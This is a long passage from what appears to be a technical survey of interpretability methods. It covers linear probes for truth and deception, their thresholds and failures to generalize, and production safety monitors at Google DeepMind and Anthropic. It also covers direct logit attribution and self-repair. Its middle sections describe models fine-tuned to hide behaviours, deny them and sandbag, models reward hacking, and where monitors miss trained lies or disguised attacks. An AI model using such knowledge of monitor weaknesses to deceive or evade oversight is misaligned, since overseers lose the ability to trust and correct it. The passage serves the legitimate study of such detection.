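### From labelled examples to a direction

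Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, looked for a truth direction in Meta's LLaMA-2 models. They limited "truth" to that of simple factual statements the models had very likely learned, about the locations of cities, the meanings of Spanish words and the sizes of numbers. All statements in a dataset followed one template, so the true and false ones differed in little except their truth. The datasets differed considerably from one another, so training a probe on one and testing it on the others was a meaningful test of whether it generalized.

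Marks and Tegmark chose the layer and token position by intervention. They gave the model two labelled examples and then a third statement, that Chicago is in Canada, which it had to mark "TRUE" or "FALSE". They copied in a single activation from a run in which "Toronto" replaced "Chicago", and repeated this for every layer and position. The copies that moved the answer towards "TRUE" fell into three groups: one over the city's name, one over the statement's last word and full stop, and one at the end of the prompt, just before the answer. The second group seemed to hold a summary of the whole statement. They took their activations from the full stop (at layer 15 in the 13-billion-parameter model). Activations at the last word sometimes clustered by the word itself, for instance by whether the statement ended in "China".

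Another common way to choose a layer is to train a probe at every layer and keep the best, but the choice can be nearly arbitrary. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, did this for deception in four of Google's Gemma 3 models, and in each the 95% interval for the best layer covered most of the network. High accuracy on the training task also doesn't guarantee that a layer will work on other kinds of statements. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, probes on early layers were nearly perfect on plain statements but ranked negated ones backwards.

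Marks and Tegmark compared logistic regression with the mean difference δ as ways to fit a direction. They scored activations with the filter Σ⁻¹δ on new statements of the kind used in training, and with δ itself on other kinds of statement. The filter may add noise on text whose variation unrelated to the feature differs from that of the training data.

A fair test also uses only information that a deployed monitor would have. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) trains probes on one deception dataset, tests them on three others, and rescales all activations by the training set's mean and spread. Rescaling each test set by its own statistics would remove part of the shift between datasets before the probes are tested, and a monitor that receives one conversation at a time cannot compute those statistics.

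### Pooling the scores and setting a threshold

A conversation has a score at every token, and the detector has to combine them. Suppose that a probe's score is 4 on 20 harmful tokens and −1 everywhere else. In a 100-token reply, the average is 0. In a 10,000-token document, it is −0.99, which is hardly different from a harmless document's. Taking the highest score avoids this dilution, but then one stray token can raise an alarm, and long texts contain more stray tokens. A moving average is a compromise:

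m_t = αz_t + (1 − α)m_{t−1}

Here z_t is the score at token t, and the detector uses the highest value of the running average m_t. With α = 0.5 and a running average of −1, a single score of 4 raises the average to 1.5, while four in a row raise it to 3.7. With a threshold of 3, the detector would flag only the run of four.

Researchers usually set the threshold using harmless text. For a false-alarm rate of 1%, they choose the score that 1% of harmless examples exceed, and the catch rate is the share of bad examples that score above it. Mistakes in setting the threshold are easy to miss because they don't change the AUROC. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained linear probes on contrasting pairs of honest and deceptive prompts, and reported catching at least 96% of deceptive responses at a false-alarm rate of 1%. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Cooney, Africa and Irving replicated the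 work at the UK's AI Security Institute and found a discrepancy in the released code for setting the threshold. After they corrected it, the catch rate was 73.2%.

A probe with a good AUROC can still miss many bad examples when the threshold is strict. AUROC compares every bad example with every harmless one, whereas a strict threshold depends only on the few highest-scoring harmless examples. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.979 for a linear probe that detects false claims by tool-using agents. At a false-alarm rate of 2% per harmless turn, the probe caught 56.8% of the bad trajectories, and at 1% it caught 18.9%.

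### What would score well by accident

Training the same probe on shuffled labels shows how well the procedure scores when the labels are unrelated to the text. The AUROC on new text should then be around 0.5, and with 100 test examples of each kind it typically varies by 0.04 by chance. If an experimenter tries 60 layers and reports the best score, that score would be about 0.6 by chance alone, assuming the layers' scores are independent. The shuffled run therefore has to repeat the whole procedure, including the choice of layer.

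Kumar used a permutation test of this kind to check whether any principal component of the differences between honest and deceptive activations stood out from chance. None did, even within one type of deception, although probes that combined five or more components scored above 0.9. A signal can evidently be spread across components that individually look like noise.

Comparing a chosen direction with random ones shows how much of its success depends on the choice of direction. Suppose two groups' average activations lie 4 standard deviations apart, with equal variation in every direction. The mean difference separates them with an AUROC of 0.998. A random direction in 4,096 dimensions typically captures 1/64 of the gap, which gives an AUROC of 0.52, or 0.48 if it points the wrong way. Real activations vary mostly along far fewer directions. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel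 and colleagues, 2026) reports fewer than 100 effective dimensions for its data, in a space of 8,192. With 100 dimensions, a random direction would typically reach 0.61 or 0.39, so 0.5 is too lenient a baseline. If random directions do much better than this, the groups probably differ in something crude, such as length or format.

Comparing probes with a classifier trained only on the text shows whether the activations add information. Kumar's text classifier, based on word frequencies, had an AUROC between about 0.48 and 0.56, while the probes reached at least 0.998. This gap doesn't prove that the activations contain information about deception that the wording lacks, because the model produced them after a system prompt told it either to be honest or to lie. The text classifier almost certainly lacked those prompts, which would have given the answer away.

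Kumar found that in 29–41% of the "deceptive" examples, the model had answered correctly despite instructions to deceive. The probes detected these examples as well as they detected the real lies, again with AUROCs of at least 0.998. They may therefore be detecting the instruction to deceive, or some intention to comply with it, rather than the false answer.

### Similar text and shifted text

Marks and Tegmark's probes transferred well between topics. In the two larger LLaMA-2 models, probes trained only on comparisons of numbers classified more than 95% of the statements about Spanish words correctly, whichever fitting method the researchers used. To check that such probes were not just responding to probable text, they trained others on non-factual passages that ended in either the most likely token or the hundredth most likely one. These did well on the Spanish words, where truth and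 probability have a correlation of 0.95. On some other datasets they did worse than chance, especially where true statements tend to be improbable. (After "The city of Paris is not in", the likeliest country is France.)

Testing a probe on a new topic changes the data only mildly if the format stays the same. In *Rift* (2026), probes trained on a small model's lies about one topic (geography, science or history) perfectly separated lies from honest answers on the other two. The paper warns that all the lies shared a template, which the probes may have learned to recognise. A stricter test would also change the format of the deception.

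Ying and colleagues collected five kinds of statements for Llama-3.3-70B, whose truth depended on definitions, empirical facts, logic, a fictional world or moral judgement. Probes trained on any one kind had an AUROC above 0.95 on new statements of that kind, and worked well on the other four. They then added two kinds of lying. In the sycophantic set, the model abandoned its own answer to a science question for the answer preferred by a user with impressive credentials. In the other set, the user had asked for false statements, so a true statement counted as dishonest.

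The probes had an AUROC of about 0.55 on both kinds of lying. On the second kind, a probe for literal truth should score near 0 and a probe for defying the user's expectations should score near 1, so the probes did not consistently track either.

When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the domains together, it did about as well on each domain as a probe trained on that domain alone. A general direction therefore existed, but training on a single kind of truth had not produced it.

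They could predict almost exactly which probes would transfer, using a cosine that takes the covariance matrix Σ of the test data into account:

cos_Σ = w_A·Σw_B / √((w_A·Σw_A)(w_B·Σw_B))

This formula explained 98% of the variation in AUROC across pairs of datasets, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. It is the correlation between the two probes' readings on the test data, so a probe whose readings correlate strongly with those of a good detector will also detect well. Two probes can be nearly perpendicular by the ordinary cosine and still give almost the same readings, if they differ mainly along directions in which the data barely vary.

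Kumar found worse failures when moving between three deception datasets. The first used a system prompt requiring false answers to factual questions, the second used role-play, and the third contained answers that contradicted what the model was estimated to believe. The table gives the AUROCs for the 27-billion-parameter model.

| Trained on | Tested on false answers | Tested on role-play | Tested on contradicted beliefs |
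|---|---|---|---|
| False answers | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| Role-play | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| Contradicted beliefs | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, but an AUROC of 0.15 would rise to 0.85 if the probe's sign were reversed. The probe is therefore responding to something that accompanies deception in one dataset and honesty in the other. A monitor's operator would not know when to reverse the sign, as with the factuality probes that flipped during long conversations.

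The full logistic probe was nearly perfect and is itself a single direction, so Kumar's conclusion that deception cannot be a single direction does not follow. Kumar based it on the top principal component, which alone had an AUROC of only 0.61 to 0.80, but that component is the direction of greatest variance and is found without using the labels. The transfer failures are better evidence that each dataset leads to a different direction, although Ying and colleagues' joint probe shows that a shared direction could still exist.

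More varied training data also help probes generalize to new styles. Kumar had the models answer in eight styles, including pirate talk, slang and formal prose. Probes trained on ordinary answers fell to chance in the largest model. Probes also trained on four of the styles averaged 0.979 in the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.983 in the largest on the other four. The probes thus succeeded on new text, but the questions and the prompted form of lying were the same as in training.

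### Lies that come from training

Most of these experiments prompted the model to deceive, but a monitor might have to detect a lie that the model learned to tell during training. Testing this is difficult, because a model fine-tuned to call the sky green is lying only if it still represents the sky as blue. Cooney and colleagues examined seven existing families of models trained to deceive, and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding.

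They therefore fine-tuned 13 models from two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models. Each had a hidden behaviour, such as treating the user as female or deliberately doing badly on mathematics questions in English, and denied it when asked. The models referred to the behaviour in their written reasoning, which is some evidence that their knowledge of it was active while they denied it.

For comparison, the researchers prompted 31 models to lie about trivia that each had answered correctly under a neutral prompt. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed. Guessing gives 0.5. Their two activation probes and a classifier based on output probabilities had median scores between 0.81 and 0.85 on the base models' prompted lies, but between 0.50 and 0.65 on the trained lies. A language model that read the written reasoning scored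 0.82 on the trained lies, but the researchers had selected models whose reasoning revealed the belief. Balanced accuracy also depends on the threshold, so part of the drop could come from scores that shifted relative to the threshold but kept their order.

Four months later, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, reported success in the same setting. They built a training set of 163,016 transcripts in 28 families, half of them containing a statement that the earlier text showed to be false. Many ended with a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and a yes or no answer. To score a new transcript, they appended such a question, ran the model once with each answer and took the difference between the probe's two scores, which cancels whatever the transcript contributes to both scores.

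In one test, two fine-tuned models denied having the same hidden goal in identical words, but one of them was lying. The researchers had removed the written reasoning, so no classifier could do better than guessing from the text. Their probe separated the two models' activations with an AUROC of 0.995 and caught 94% of the lies at a false-alarm rate of 3%. The probe may have detected differences between the two separately fine-tuned networks that were unrelated to lying. This is less likely given another evaluation, in which probes distinguished transcripts about a model's real hidden goal from transcripts about other goals with an AUROC of up to 0.997.

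The probe that scored 0.995 was a small transformer, not a dot product, and it took in activations from six layers and every token of the final exchange. The result therefore shows that the activations contained the information, but not that any single direction carried it. It is also unclear how much of the improvement over Cooney and colleagues came from the more complex probe and how much from the training data.

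### Monitors built for use

Probes add little computation when used as monitors because they reuse activations that the model already computes. The Anthropic paper *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) estimates that a linear probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Even a small separate classifier, with 4 billion parameters, needs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

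Google DeepMind's monitor looks for requests to help with cyberattacks. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, set its threshold by adding up errors with unequal weights. A false alarm on ordinary traffic counted 50, a missed attack 5, and a false alarm on a harmless question about cybersecurity 2. They trained most of their probes only on short prompts and then tested them on, among other things, prompts of up to a million tokens with a harmful request placed among computer code. These are the company's own figures:

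| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Attacks in long prompts missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Known jailbreaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 70.5% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% | 3.0% |
| Attention probe with sliding window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted as a classifier | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% | 8.7% |

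The linear probe with averaging fails on long prompts because, as explained earlier, the ordinary code outweighs the request in the average. Using the highest moving average detects almost all of these attacks, but also flags more than one in eight harmless long prompts. The company selected a more complex probe for further tests. It passes each activation through a small neural network, computes averages over windows of ten tokens, using weights that depend on the activations, and takes the highest. Training on long prompts would have been another solution, at about 22 times the training cost.

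Even the selected probe missed 26% of attacks spread over several turns and 42% of attacks that another model had disguised as stories. Kramár and colleagues say that their findings informed monitors now running on Gemini, and that their techniques do little against attackers who adapt. They also combined the probe with a language model, which classified only the prompts for which the probe's score was inconclusive. When 8% of prompts went to the language model, the combination made fewer weighted errors than the probe or the language model alone, though the error bars were wide.

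Anthropic's monitor for help with chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological weapons is closer to a plain dot product. Cunningham and colleagues join the activations from all layers into one long vector and take its dot product with a single weight vector, which is the same as summing one dot product per layer. They average the scores over 16 tokens during training and use a moving average afterwards.

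Training such a probe raises a problem that doesn't arise with single statements, because the label describes a whole exchange but the probe has to score it while the model is still writing. A harmful exchange may begin harmlessly. The researchers therefore weighted each token's error in proportion to exp(z̄_t/τ), where z̄_t is the smoothed score and τ = 1. A token with a smoothed score of 4 then counts about 150 times as much as one with a score of −1. As a result, the harmless opening hardly affects training, while a confident false alarm is penalized heavily.

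With its threshold set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations, this probe missed roughly 1.4% of about 7,000 recorded attempts to get round the safeguards. It almost matched a language-model classifier that needs much more compute, but flagged more harmless scientific requests. In the full system, the probe checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to the language model, and the system averages their two scores. In a month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic, which only recorded what the system would have done, the probe passed on about 5.5% of traffic and the system would have refused 0.05%. Testers also spent some 1,700 hours deliberately attacking the system and found one serious weakness. These too are the company's own figures, and the trial and attacks tested the combined system, so they do not show what the probe would achieve alone.

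Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, used the simplest method to detect *reward hacking*, in which a model earns its training reward by a shortcut such as copying the answers. Its *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) computes a mean-difference direction from simple synthetic examples of code. To check what the direction represented, the researchers looked for the internet text with the highest readings, and found passages about gaming speed tests and about a program that hid information to cheat. This check is useful because nobody chose those passages for training. The company also claims that its probes catch cases that monitors of written reasoning miss.

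Hollinsworth and colleagues compared probes with text monitors on agents that had to complete an ordinary computing task and, in some runs, a hidden one. Only steps from the first hostile action onwards counted as positive, so a probe that only detected the hidden instruction would have raised false alarms on earlier steps. The best probes had an AUROC of 0.987 on one benchmark and 0.980 on another, slightly above the best text monitor's 0.977 and 0.976. The text monitors did not receive the agent's reasoning or system prompt, and the comparison omitted some of the most capable commercial models because they refused too many requests. The researchers also used a more specific follow-up question on the second benchmark, where a vaguer one had caused false alarms in long runs.

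### When bad sessions are rare

None of these scores says what share of alarms will be true, because that depends on how common the target is. Let p be the share of sessions that are bad, r the catch rate and q the false-alarm rate. Then

share of alarms that are true = rp / (rp + q(1 − p))

Take, purely as an illustration, a monitor that catches 94% of bad sessions and flags 8.7% of good ones. In 1,000 sessions it produces:

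| Share of sessions that are bad | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 470 | 43.5 | 92% |
| 1% | 9.4 | 86.1 | 9.8% |
| 0.1% | 0.94 | 86.9 | 1.1% |

The first row is realistic in some settings. Goodfire says three leading open models reward-hacked in 50–96% of runs on three common benchmarks, so most alarms there would be correct. If only one session in 1,000 is bad, the same monitor raises about 93 false alarms for every true one. For half of its alarms to be correct at that rate, it would have to flag no more than about 0.09% of good sessions while still catching 94% of bad ones.

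A stricter threshold can increase the share of alarms that are false. In *AgentDecept*, halving the false-alarm rate cut the catch rate to a third. Those false-alarm rates are per turn. At 2% per turn, about a third of harmless 20-turn sessions would raise at least one alarm if errors are independent.

Passing alarms to a second check is easier than perfecting the first. In the illustration, if the second check confirms 90% of the true alarms and 1% of the false ones, about 0.85 true alarms and 0.87 false ones remain, so roughly half are correct. This assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes. A probe may be especially valuable here because Cunningham and colleagues found that its scores correlated less with those of a language-model classifier than the scores of two such classifiers did with each other. In their trial, over 99% of the exchanges that the probe passed on would have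 gone through without a refusal. That would be intolerable if the probe made the final decision, but using it as a first filter saved most of the computation.

### Readable information and used information

If a detector passes the controls and works on text that differs from its training data, the activations contain information about the property and a detector of that type can extract it. If the detector fails, the information may still be present. Ying and colleagues' narrowly trained probes, for example, failed on sycophantic lies that a more broadly trained probe could detect in the same activations.

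Even perfect detection would not show that the network uses the information. Marks and Tegmark trained two probes for LLaMA-2-13B on statements about cities, and both were about equally accurate on statements about Spanish words. They then added each probe's direction to the activations of false statements and measured how far the model's answers moved towards those it gives for true statements, where 0 is no movement and 1 is all the way. The logistic-regression direction scored 0.13 and the mean-difference direction 0.77, a gap that detection accuracy alone could not have revealed. The mean-difference direction from the dataset of likely and unlikely text scored 0.70, although probes trained on that dataset did not detect truth reliably.

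Ying and colleagues observed something similar in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Steering along directions specific to one kind of truth increased the model's preference for correct answers over incorrect ones by an average of 0.05 in log probability. Steering along the general direction, which detected truth across the widest range of cases, reduced that preference by 0.07. Both effects are small.

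*AgentDecept* replayed trajectories produced by Google's Gemini through a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, to obtain activations for the probe. The result shows that GLM's activations contain information about false claims in a text it is processing, but it cannot show what Gemini represented when it made those claims, or whether any such representation influenced them.

Fel and colleagues point out that training a model against a detector can change what the detector measures, so test results also apply only to the model as it was when tested.

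## Attributing a prediction to components and checking the result by removal

A successful detector shows that an activation contains some information, but not which parts of the network put it there. Direct logit attribution instead starts from the prediction and measures how much each component wrote along the output tokens' vectors.

### Deriving the shares

Let r = e + c₁ + … + cₙ be the activation after the last layer, at the position where the model predicts the next token. The network normalises r before it computes the scores. LayerNorm, the form used in GPT-2, subtracts the average of the entries, divides by their standard deviation S, multiplies each entry by a learned constant and adds another. In the version described earlier, S is the root mean square and there is no subtraction. As *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* (2024) explains, we can fold all of these steps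 except the division into the neighbouring weights. If v_y is the output vector of token y after this folding, then

score(y) = r·v_y / S + b_y

where b_y does not depend on the input.

Adding the same amount to every token's score leaves the probabilities unchanged. A component that raised all the scores by 3 would get a share of 3 in the score for "Mary" without making "Mary" any likelier. Researchers therefore often attribute the gap between two candidate tokens, A and B. With d = v_A − v_B,

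score(A) − score(B) = (e·d + c₁·d + … + cₙ·d) / S + b_A − b_B

and the share of component i is cᵢ·d / S. (Here d keeps its full length, because the scores depend on it.)

For the run that produced r, this sum is exact because every term is divided by the same S, the value the network computed on that run. Removing a component generally changes both S, which depends on the whole of r, and the outputs of later components, which respond to what earlier ones wrote. A component's share may therefore differ from the amount by which the gap would shrink without it.

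### When removal changes the scale

Suppose two components have dot products of 6 and 2 with d, and S is 4. Their shares are 1.5 and 0.5, so the gap is 2.0. Removing the second component shortens the activation, so suppose S falls to 3.6. The gap is then 6/3.6 = 1.67. It falls by 0.33 rather than by the second component's share of 0.5, because the smaller S raises the first component's share from 1.5 to 1.67.

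Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, derive the general formula for a component whose removal affects nothing but the scale. If the scale changes from S to S′ and the component's share changes by Δ, then

change in score = (S/S′ − 1) × old score + (S/S′) × Δ

In the example, the first term is +0.22 and the second is −0.56, which together give −0.33. The first term grows with the score itself, so a small change of scale can have a large effect. Rushing and Nanda mention that removing a head in the last layer can shorten the activation by about 5%. With a gap of 10 and a share of 1, the formula then gives a fall of about 0.53, roughly half the share.

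Removing a component can raise the score. In the two-component example, this happens if S falls below 3. Rushing and Nanda observed it in Pythia-160M, a small language model, when they set the output of certain last-layer heads to zero on tokens where the head's own contribution was positive.

One remedy is to remove the normalisation. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 models, including the largest, to work without it. In these models, a component's share is exactly how much the score would fall if we removed the component's output at the very end and changed nothing else. Removing normalisation did not significantly improve attribution patching, a method that uses gradients to estimate the effect of replacing a component's output. Its errors must therefore come mainly from other non-linear steps, such as attention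 and the MLPs, which remain a problem for any estimate of a component's full effect.

### From a name to a conflict of instructions

Wang and colleagues' 2022 study of GPT-2 small is the best-known use of the method. It used the task described earlier, in which the correct next word is "Mary" and not "John". The study computed how much each head contributed to the gap between the two names' logits, and this singled out a few heads in the later layers. These "name movers" attend to Mary's name earlier in the sentence and write in the direction of her name's token vector. Other heads, the "negative name movers", write in the opposite direction.

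Wang and colleagues then removed the name movers, and the gap fell by much less than those heads' shares implied. Other heads, which had contributed little before, now performed the same function, and the paper calls them backup name movers. The study became the standard example of attribution and gave the first sign that a component's share can differ from the effect of removing it.

Language models often obey a user's request when it conflicts with the system's instructions, which are supposed to take priority. In 2026, Zeng and colleagues used attribution to address this. Their method splits each head's contribution to the next token's score by source, as described in the first section, and selects the heads where the user's instruction contributes more than the system's by some margin. In those heads, it scales up the vectors drawn from the system's instruction and scales down those from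 the user's, which multiplies each contribution by the chosen factor.

On one set of conflicting prompts, Llama-3.1-8B followed the system's instruction 6.8% of the time before the edit and 83.5% after it. On another set, the edit raised the 70-billion-parameter model's rate from 4.9% to 92.0%, while adding a sentence that stressed the importance of the system's instruction raised it to only 31.7%. These results show that the procedure works as a whole. To know whether the attribution step contributed, we would also need to know how well the same edit works on heads with small shares.

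### Attributing a probe's score

The derivation also applies to directions that don't belong to an output token, though the result is only as meaningful as the direction. A probe's score can be divided among the components before its layer in the same way. The calculation is simpler because the score is a dot product with the unnormalised activation, so there is no normalisation scale to account for.

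In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) developed this into a method they call concept-targeted attribution. They constructed directions for toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. They used the mean difference for attribution and a covariance-corrected filter only to measure accuracy. This matches the theory, since attribution is meant to find which components wrote the property into the residual stream.

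To divide the score more finely than by component, they replaced each MLP with a *transcoder*, a sparse dictionary trained to reproduce the MLP's output. Each active dictionary entry, or feature, adds its own vector to the residual stream. Features also affect later features, and the method traces these effects backwards from the probe's score, treating attention patterns and normalisation scales as constants. This gives a list of the features that affect the probe's score on each prompt. Running the same procedure from the next token's score gives a second list.

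The researchers then removed, in turn, the features only on the probe's list, those only on the token's list, and those on both. The table shows the probe's score in Gemma after each removal and the share of prompts on which the model's next token changed.

| Concept | Score before | Probe-only features removed | Token-only features removed | Shared features removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 102.5 | 41.3 (0%) | 101.8 (100%) | 36.5 (38%) |
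| Sentiment | 28.3 | −12.1 (0%) | 28.7 (100%) | 0.6 (30%) |
| Reasoning | −21.4 | −16.4 (0%) | −20.9 (92%) | −11.2 (17%) |
| Truthfulness | 41.9 | 29.8 (25%) | 41.8 (100%) | 2.9 (67%) |

Palit and colleagues conclude that encoding a concept and generating text rely on separate circuits. The second and third columns of scores fit this conclusion well for toxicity and sentiment. However, a feature counts as probe-only because it is not on the token's list, so removing it should not affect the token if the attributions are accurate. The result is therefore better evidence for the attributions than for separate circuits.

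The last column also limits the claim. Removing the shared features lowered the toxicity score slightly more than removing the probe-only ones. For truthfulness, removing the shared features cut the score by 93% and changed two-thirds of the tokens, while removing the probe-only features had a modest effect on the score and changed a quarter of the tokens. The experiment also examined only the next token. A model that has just processed an insult in a neutral report may use that information several words later, which this test would miss.

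The contrast between probe-only and token-only features also appeared in Llama, with two odd results. Removing the shared features raised the toxicity score from 0.43 to 0.67. The truthfulness probe, which was right only 55% of the time, had about 11 probe-only features, and removing them had no effect.

Applying attribution to a probe can also show what the probe responds to. The most informative feature for sentiment was active on 87 of 100 prompts and about equally active for good and bad film reviews, so it evidently marks the text as a review. One of the most informative features for truthfulness responded to the names of cities and countries, which is useful when the false statements in the data misplace cities, but probably not otherwise.

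### Gradients as a local alternative

Attribution divides up a score that the network has already produced. A different question is how the score would change if the activation moved slightly along a direction. For a score f and a small step ε,

f(a + εu) ≈ f(a) + ε ∇f(a)·u

where ∇f(a), the gradient, lists how fast f changes with each entry of the activation. Its dot product with u is the *concept sensitivity*. Pahde and colleagues used this quantity to test whether image networks relied on the parts of artificial birds.

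TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), which Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018, measures how sensitive a class's output is to a small step along a concept direction. The experimenter collects pictures that show a concept, such as stripes, and others that do not, trains a linear classifier on their activations at some layer, and uses the classifier's weights as the direction. The TCAV score is the share of a class's pictures, say of zebras, for which the sensitivity is positive, regardless of its size. Because the direction is a filter, chosen to separate the two sets of pictures, a step along it may also change other properties.

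Sensitivity accounts for everything between the layer and the output, including the normalisation, but only for very small steps. Suppose a score rises with the reading x until x = 1 and then stays flat, so f = min(x, 1). At x = 2 the sensitivity is zero, even though projecting out the direction would lower the score from 1 to 0. At x = 0.5 the sensitivity is 1, although there is less of the property to remove.

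Integrated gradients fix this by averaging the gradient along a path from a baseline to the actual value, then multiplying that average by the distance between the two. In the example, the gradient is 1 for half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 for the rest, so the result is 2 × 0.5 = 1, the full effect of removal.

Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026), in *Contrastive Concept Importance*, use integrated gradients to divide the gap between two image classes among ten concept directions, which they extract without labels from pictures of one of the classes. They apply the method near the end of a ResNet50. If only averaging and a linear layer follow that point, as in a standard ResNet50, the gradient is constant and each direction's share reduces to a dot product with the difference between the two class vectors, as in direct logit attribution.

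Looking at the gap between two class scores changes which concepts seem important. A concept taken from pictures of beagles favoured "English foxhound" over "beagle". Several others raised both scores by similar amounts, so they contributed little to the gap. Visser and colleagues checked the rankings on 202 pairs of classes by projecting out two directions at a time. Removing the directions their method ranked highest changed the gap more than removing random directions or the top directions from an ordinary single-class ranking. The advantage over the single-class ranking was clearest for concepts that favoured the other class. Visser and colleagues advise caution about the size of each concept's share of the gap, because the ten concepts reproduce the activations imperfectly.

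### When later heads erase what an earlier head wrote

A vector added to a transformer's residual stream may not stay there, because a later component can read it and add its negative. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (Janiak, Rager and colleagues, 2023) describes a clear case in GELU-4L, a four-layer transformer with a width of 512 and eight heads per layer.

They tracked how much of a component's output b was still present in the activation a with the ratio

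a·b / |b|²

which is 1 when the whole of b is present and nothing else contributes along it. For one head in the first layer the ratio rose to about 1 after the head had written, stayed there through the second layer, and fell almost to 0 at the attention heads of the third. Six of the eight heads there wrote in the opposite direction. Together they cancelled 90.7% of the early head's output in the median case, and between 70% and 113% in the middle half of cases.

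To check whether these heads were responding to the early one, the researchers subtracted its output from the input that determines what the six heads write. The ratio after the third layer's attention was then 0.91, compared with 0.12 in an ordinary run. The cancellation therefore depends on what the early head wrote, and the six heads don't just happen to write in the opposite direction.

Direct logit attribution counts what the early head writes and what later heads erase as separate contributions. On random text, the early head's contribution to the logit difference between the two most likely tokens had a correlation of −0.70 with the part of the later heads' contribution that came from erasing the early head's output. The fitted line had a slope of −0.61, so on average the later heads cancelled about 61% of the early head's apparent contribution.

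Janiak and colleagues then looked for prompts that would make the error obvious. They picked four tokens whose vectors lie close to the early head's usual output, and wrote prompts for which each was the right answer. For example, the model completes "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the" with "bottom". According to attribution, the early head favours "bottom" over "top". But when the researchers replaced the head's input with unrelated text 300 times, its contribution hardly changed, so the head cannot be using the prompt to choose between the two words. The contributions of four other heads with high scores changed a great deal under the same test.

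Centring, described in the first section, would catch this mistake. If the head's share is about the same on unrelated text, subtracting its average leaves nearly zero. Janiak and colleagues similarly suggest averaging over prompts with different right answers so that constant contributions cancel. They also recommend checking shares by patching, which replaces a component's output with its output on another input and then runs the rest of the network.

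The study covers one head in one small model on four hand-picked prompts, so it cannot show how often attribution is misleading. Erasure also occurs in larger models. According to *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026), McGrath and colleagues found late MLPs in the 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model that erase the leading token.

### Self-repair

Because of erasure, removing a component can lower a score by less than the component's share. Suppose that an early component adds 1 to a score and a later one, in response, subtracts 0.7. Removing the early component also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3. Since the early component's share was 1, the network seems to have repaired most of the damage. Rushing and Nanda define *self-repair* as the actual change in the score minus the change in the component's own share, which here is −0.3 − (−1) = 0.7.

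The experiments used a million tokens of ordinary text in Pythia-1B and smaller samples in several larger models, including Llama-7B. Each experiment replaced one head's output with that head's output on other text. For many heads in the later layers, the score of the correct token fell by less than the head's share of it. This compensation was usually incomplete, and it varied too much between tokens to fit a simple rule such as "70% of the effect comes back". On some tokens the score ended up higher than before. One head in Pythia-410M had substantial shares, but its share on a token had no clear relation to the effect of removing the head.

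The normalisation accounts for part of this, because removing a component can lower the scale S, which amplifies whatever remains. In Pythia models, self-repair occurs even when a head in the last layer is removed, although no other component comes after it that could respond. For one such head in Pythia-160M, on the 2% of tokens where its share was highest, replacing its output with its output on other text lowered S in 91% of cases. Replacing it with its average output lowered S in 99% of cases, and replacing it with zero always did.

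Rushing and Nanda estimate that, in many layers, the normalisation makes up for around 30% of a head's share on average. They limited each token's percentage to between 0 and 100 because the raw ratios were sometimes enormous. They treat the estimate as a sign that the effect exists, not as a precise measurement.

Another part of the repair comes from MLP neurons that perform erasure, as in the example with 0.7. A few neurons often account for much of the repair. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons per layer, the most important neuron made up for at least a tenth of one head's share in over 40% of the cases examined. The neurons involved differ from prompt to prompt. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most important on more than 16% of the tokens tested.

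The backup heads in GPT-2 small seem to be a third mechanism, but the explanation is disputed. Rushing and Nanda point out that these heads also move names in other kinds of text. When given the input that the name movers normally receive, the backup heads began to move names there too. On this view, several heads can move names, and the later ones stay inactive when an earlier one has already done so. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* argues that much apparent repair comes from opposition already present in the undisturbed model. In the name task, seven heads opposed the name movers, and this opposition shrank as the name movers' output did. The two accounts could each be right about different heads.

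The usual method of removing one component at a time is also poor at finding backups. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked the heads of GPT-2 small by the effect of removing each one alone, and this ranking separated the eight known backup heads from the others with an AUROC of only 0.60. Ranking the heads by how much their importance grew after the three main name movers were removed gave an AUROC of 0.94.

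### What a share can be evidence for

Defenders of direct logit attribution can reply that the shares are still correct, because the method measures a *direct effect*, which is how much the score would change if a component's output were removed from the final sum and everything else stayed the same. In GELU-4L, the early head does push towards "bottom" and other heads push against it, but it is a mistake to conclude from this that the prediction depends on the early head.

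This reply is sound, apart from the approximation in the scale, but it leaves out much of what people want from an attribution. An explanation of why a model said "bottom" usually has to include the components it needed to say that word. Shares miss some of these components altogether. In the name task, for example, certain earlier heads affect where the name movers attend but write little along any name's vector.

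Removal is no final authority either. Rushing and Nanda ask what the "true effect" of a head would be if it had a large share and the network compensated fully for its loss. We could call the head irrelevant, or important but replaceable, and the two measurements together say more than a choice between those labels. Some made-up numbers show how they can combine:

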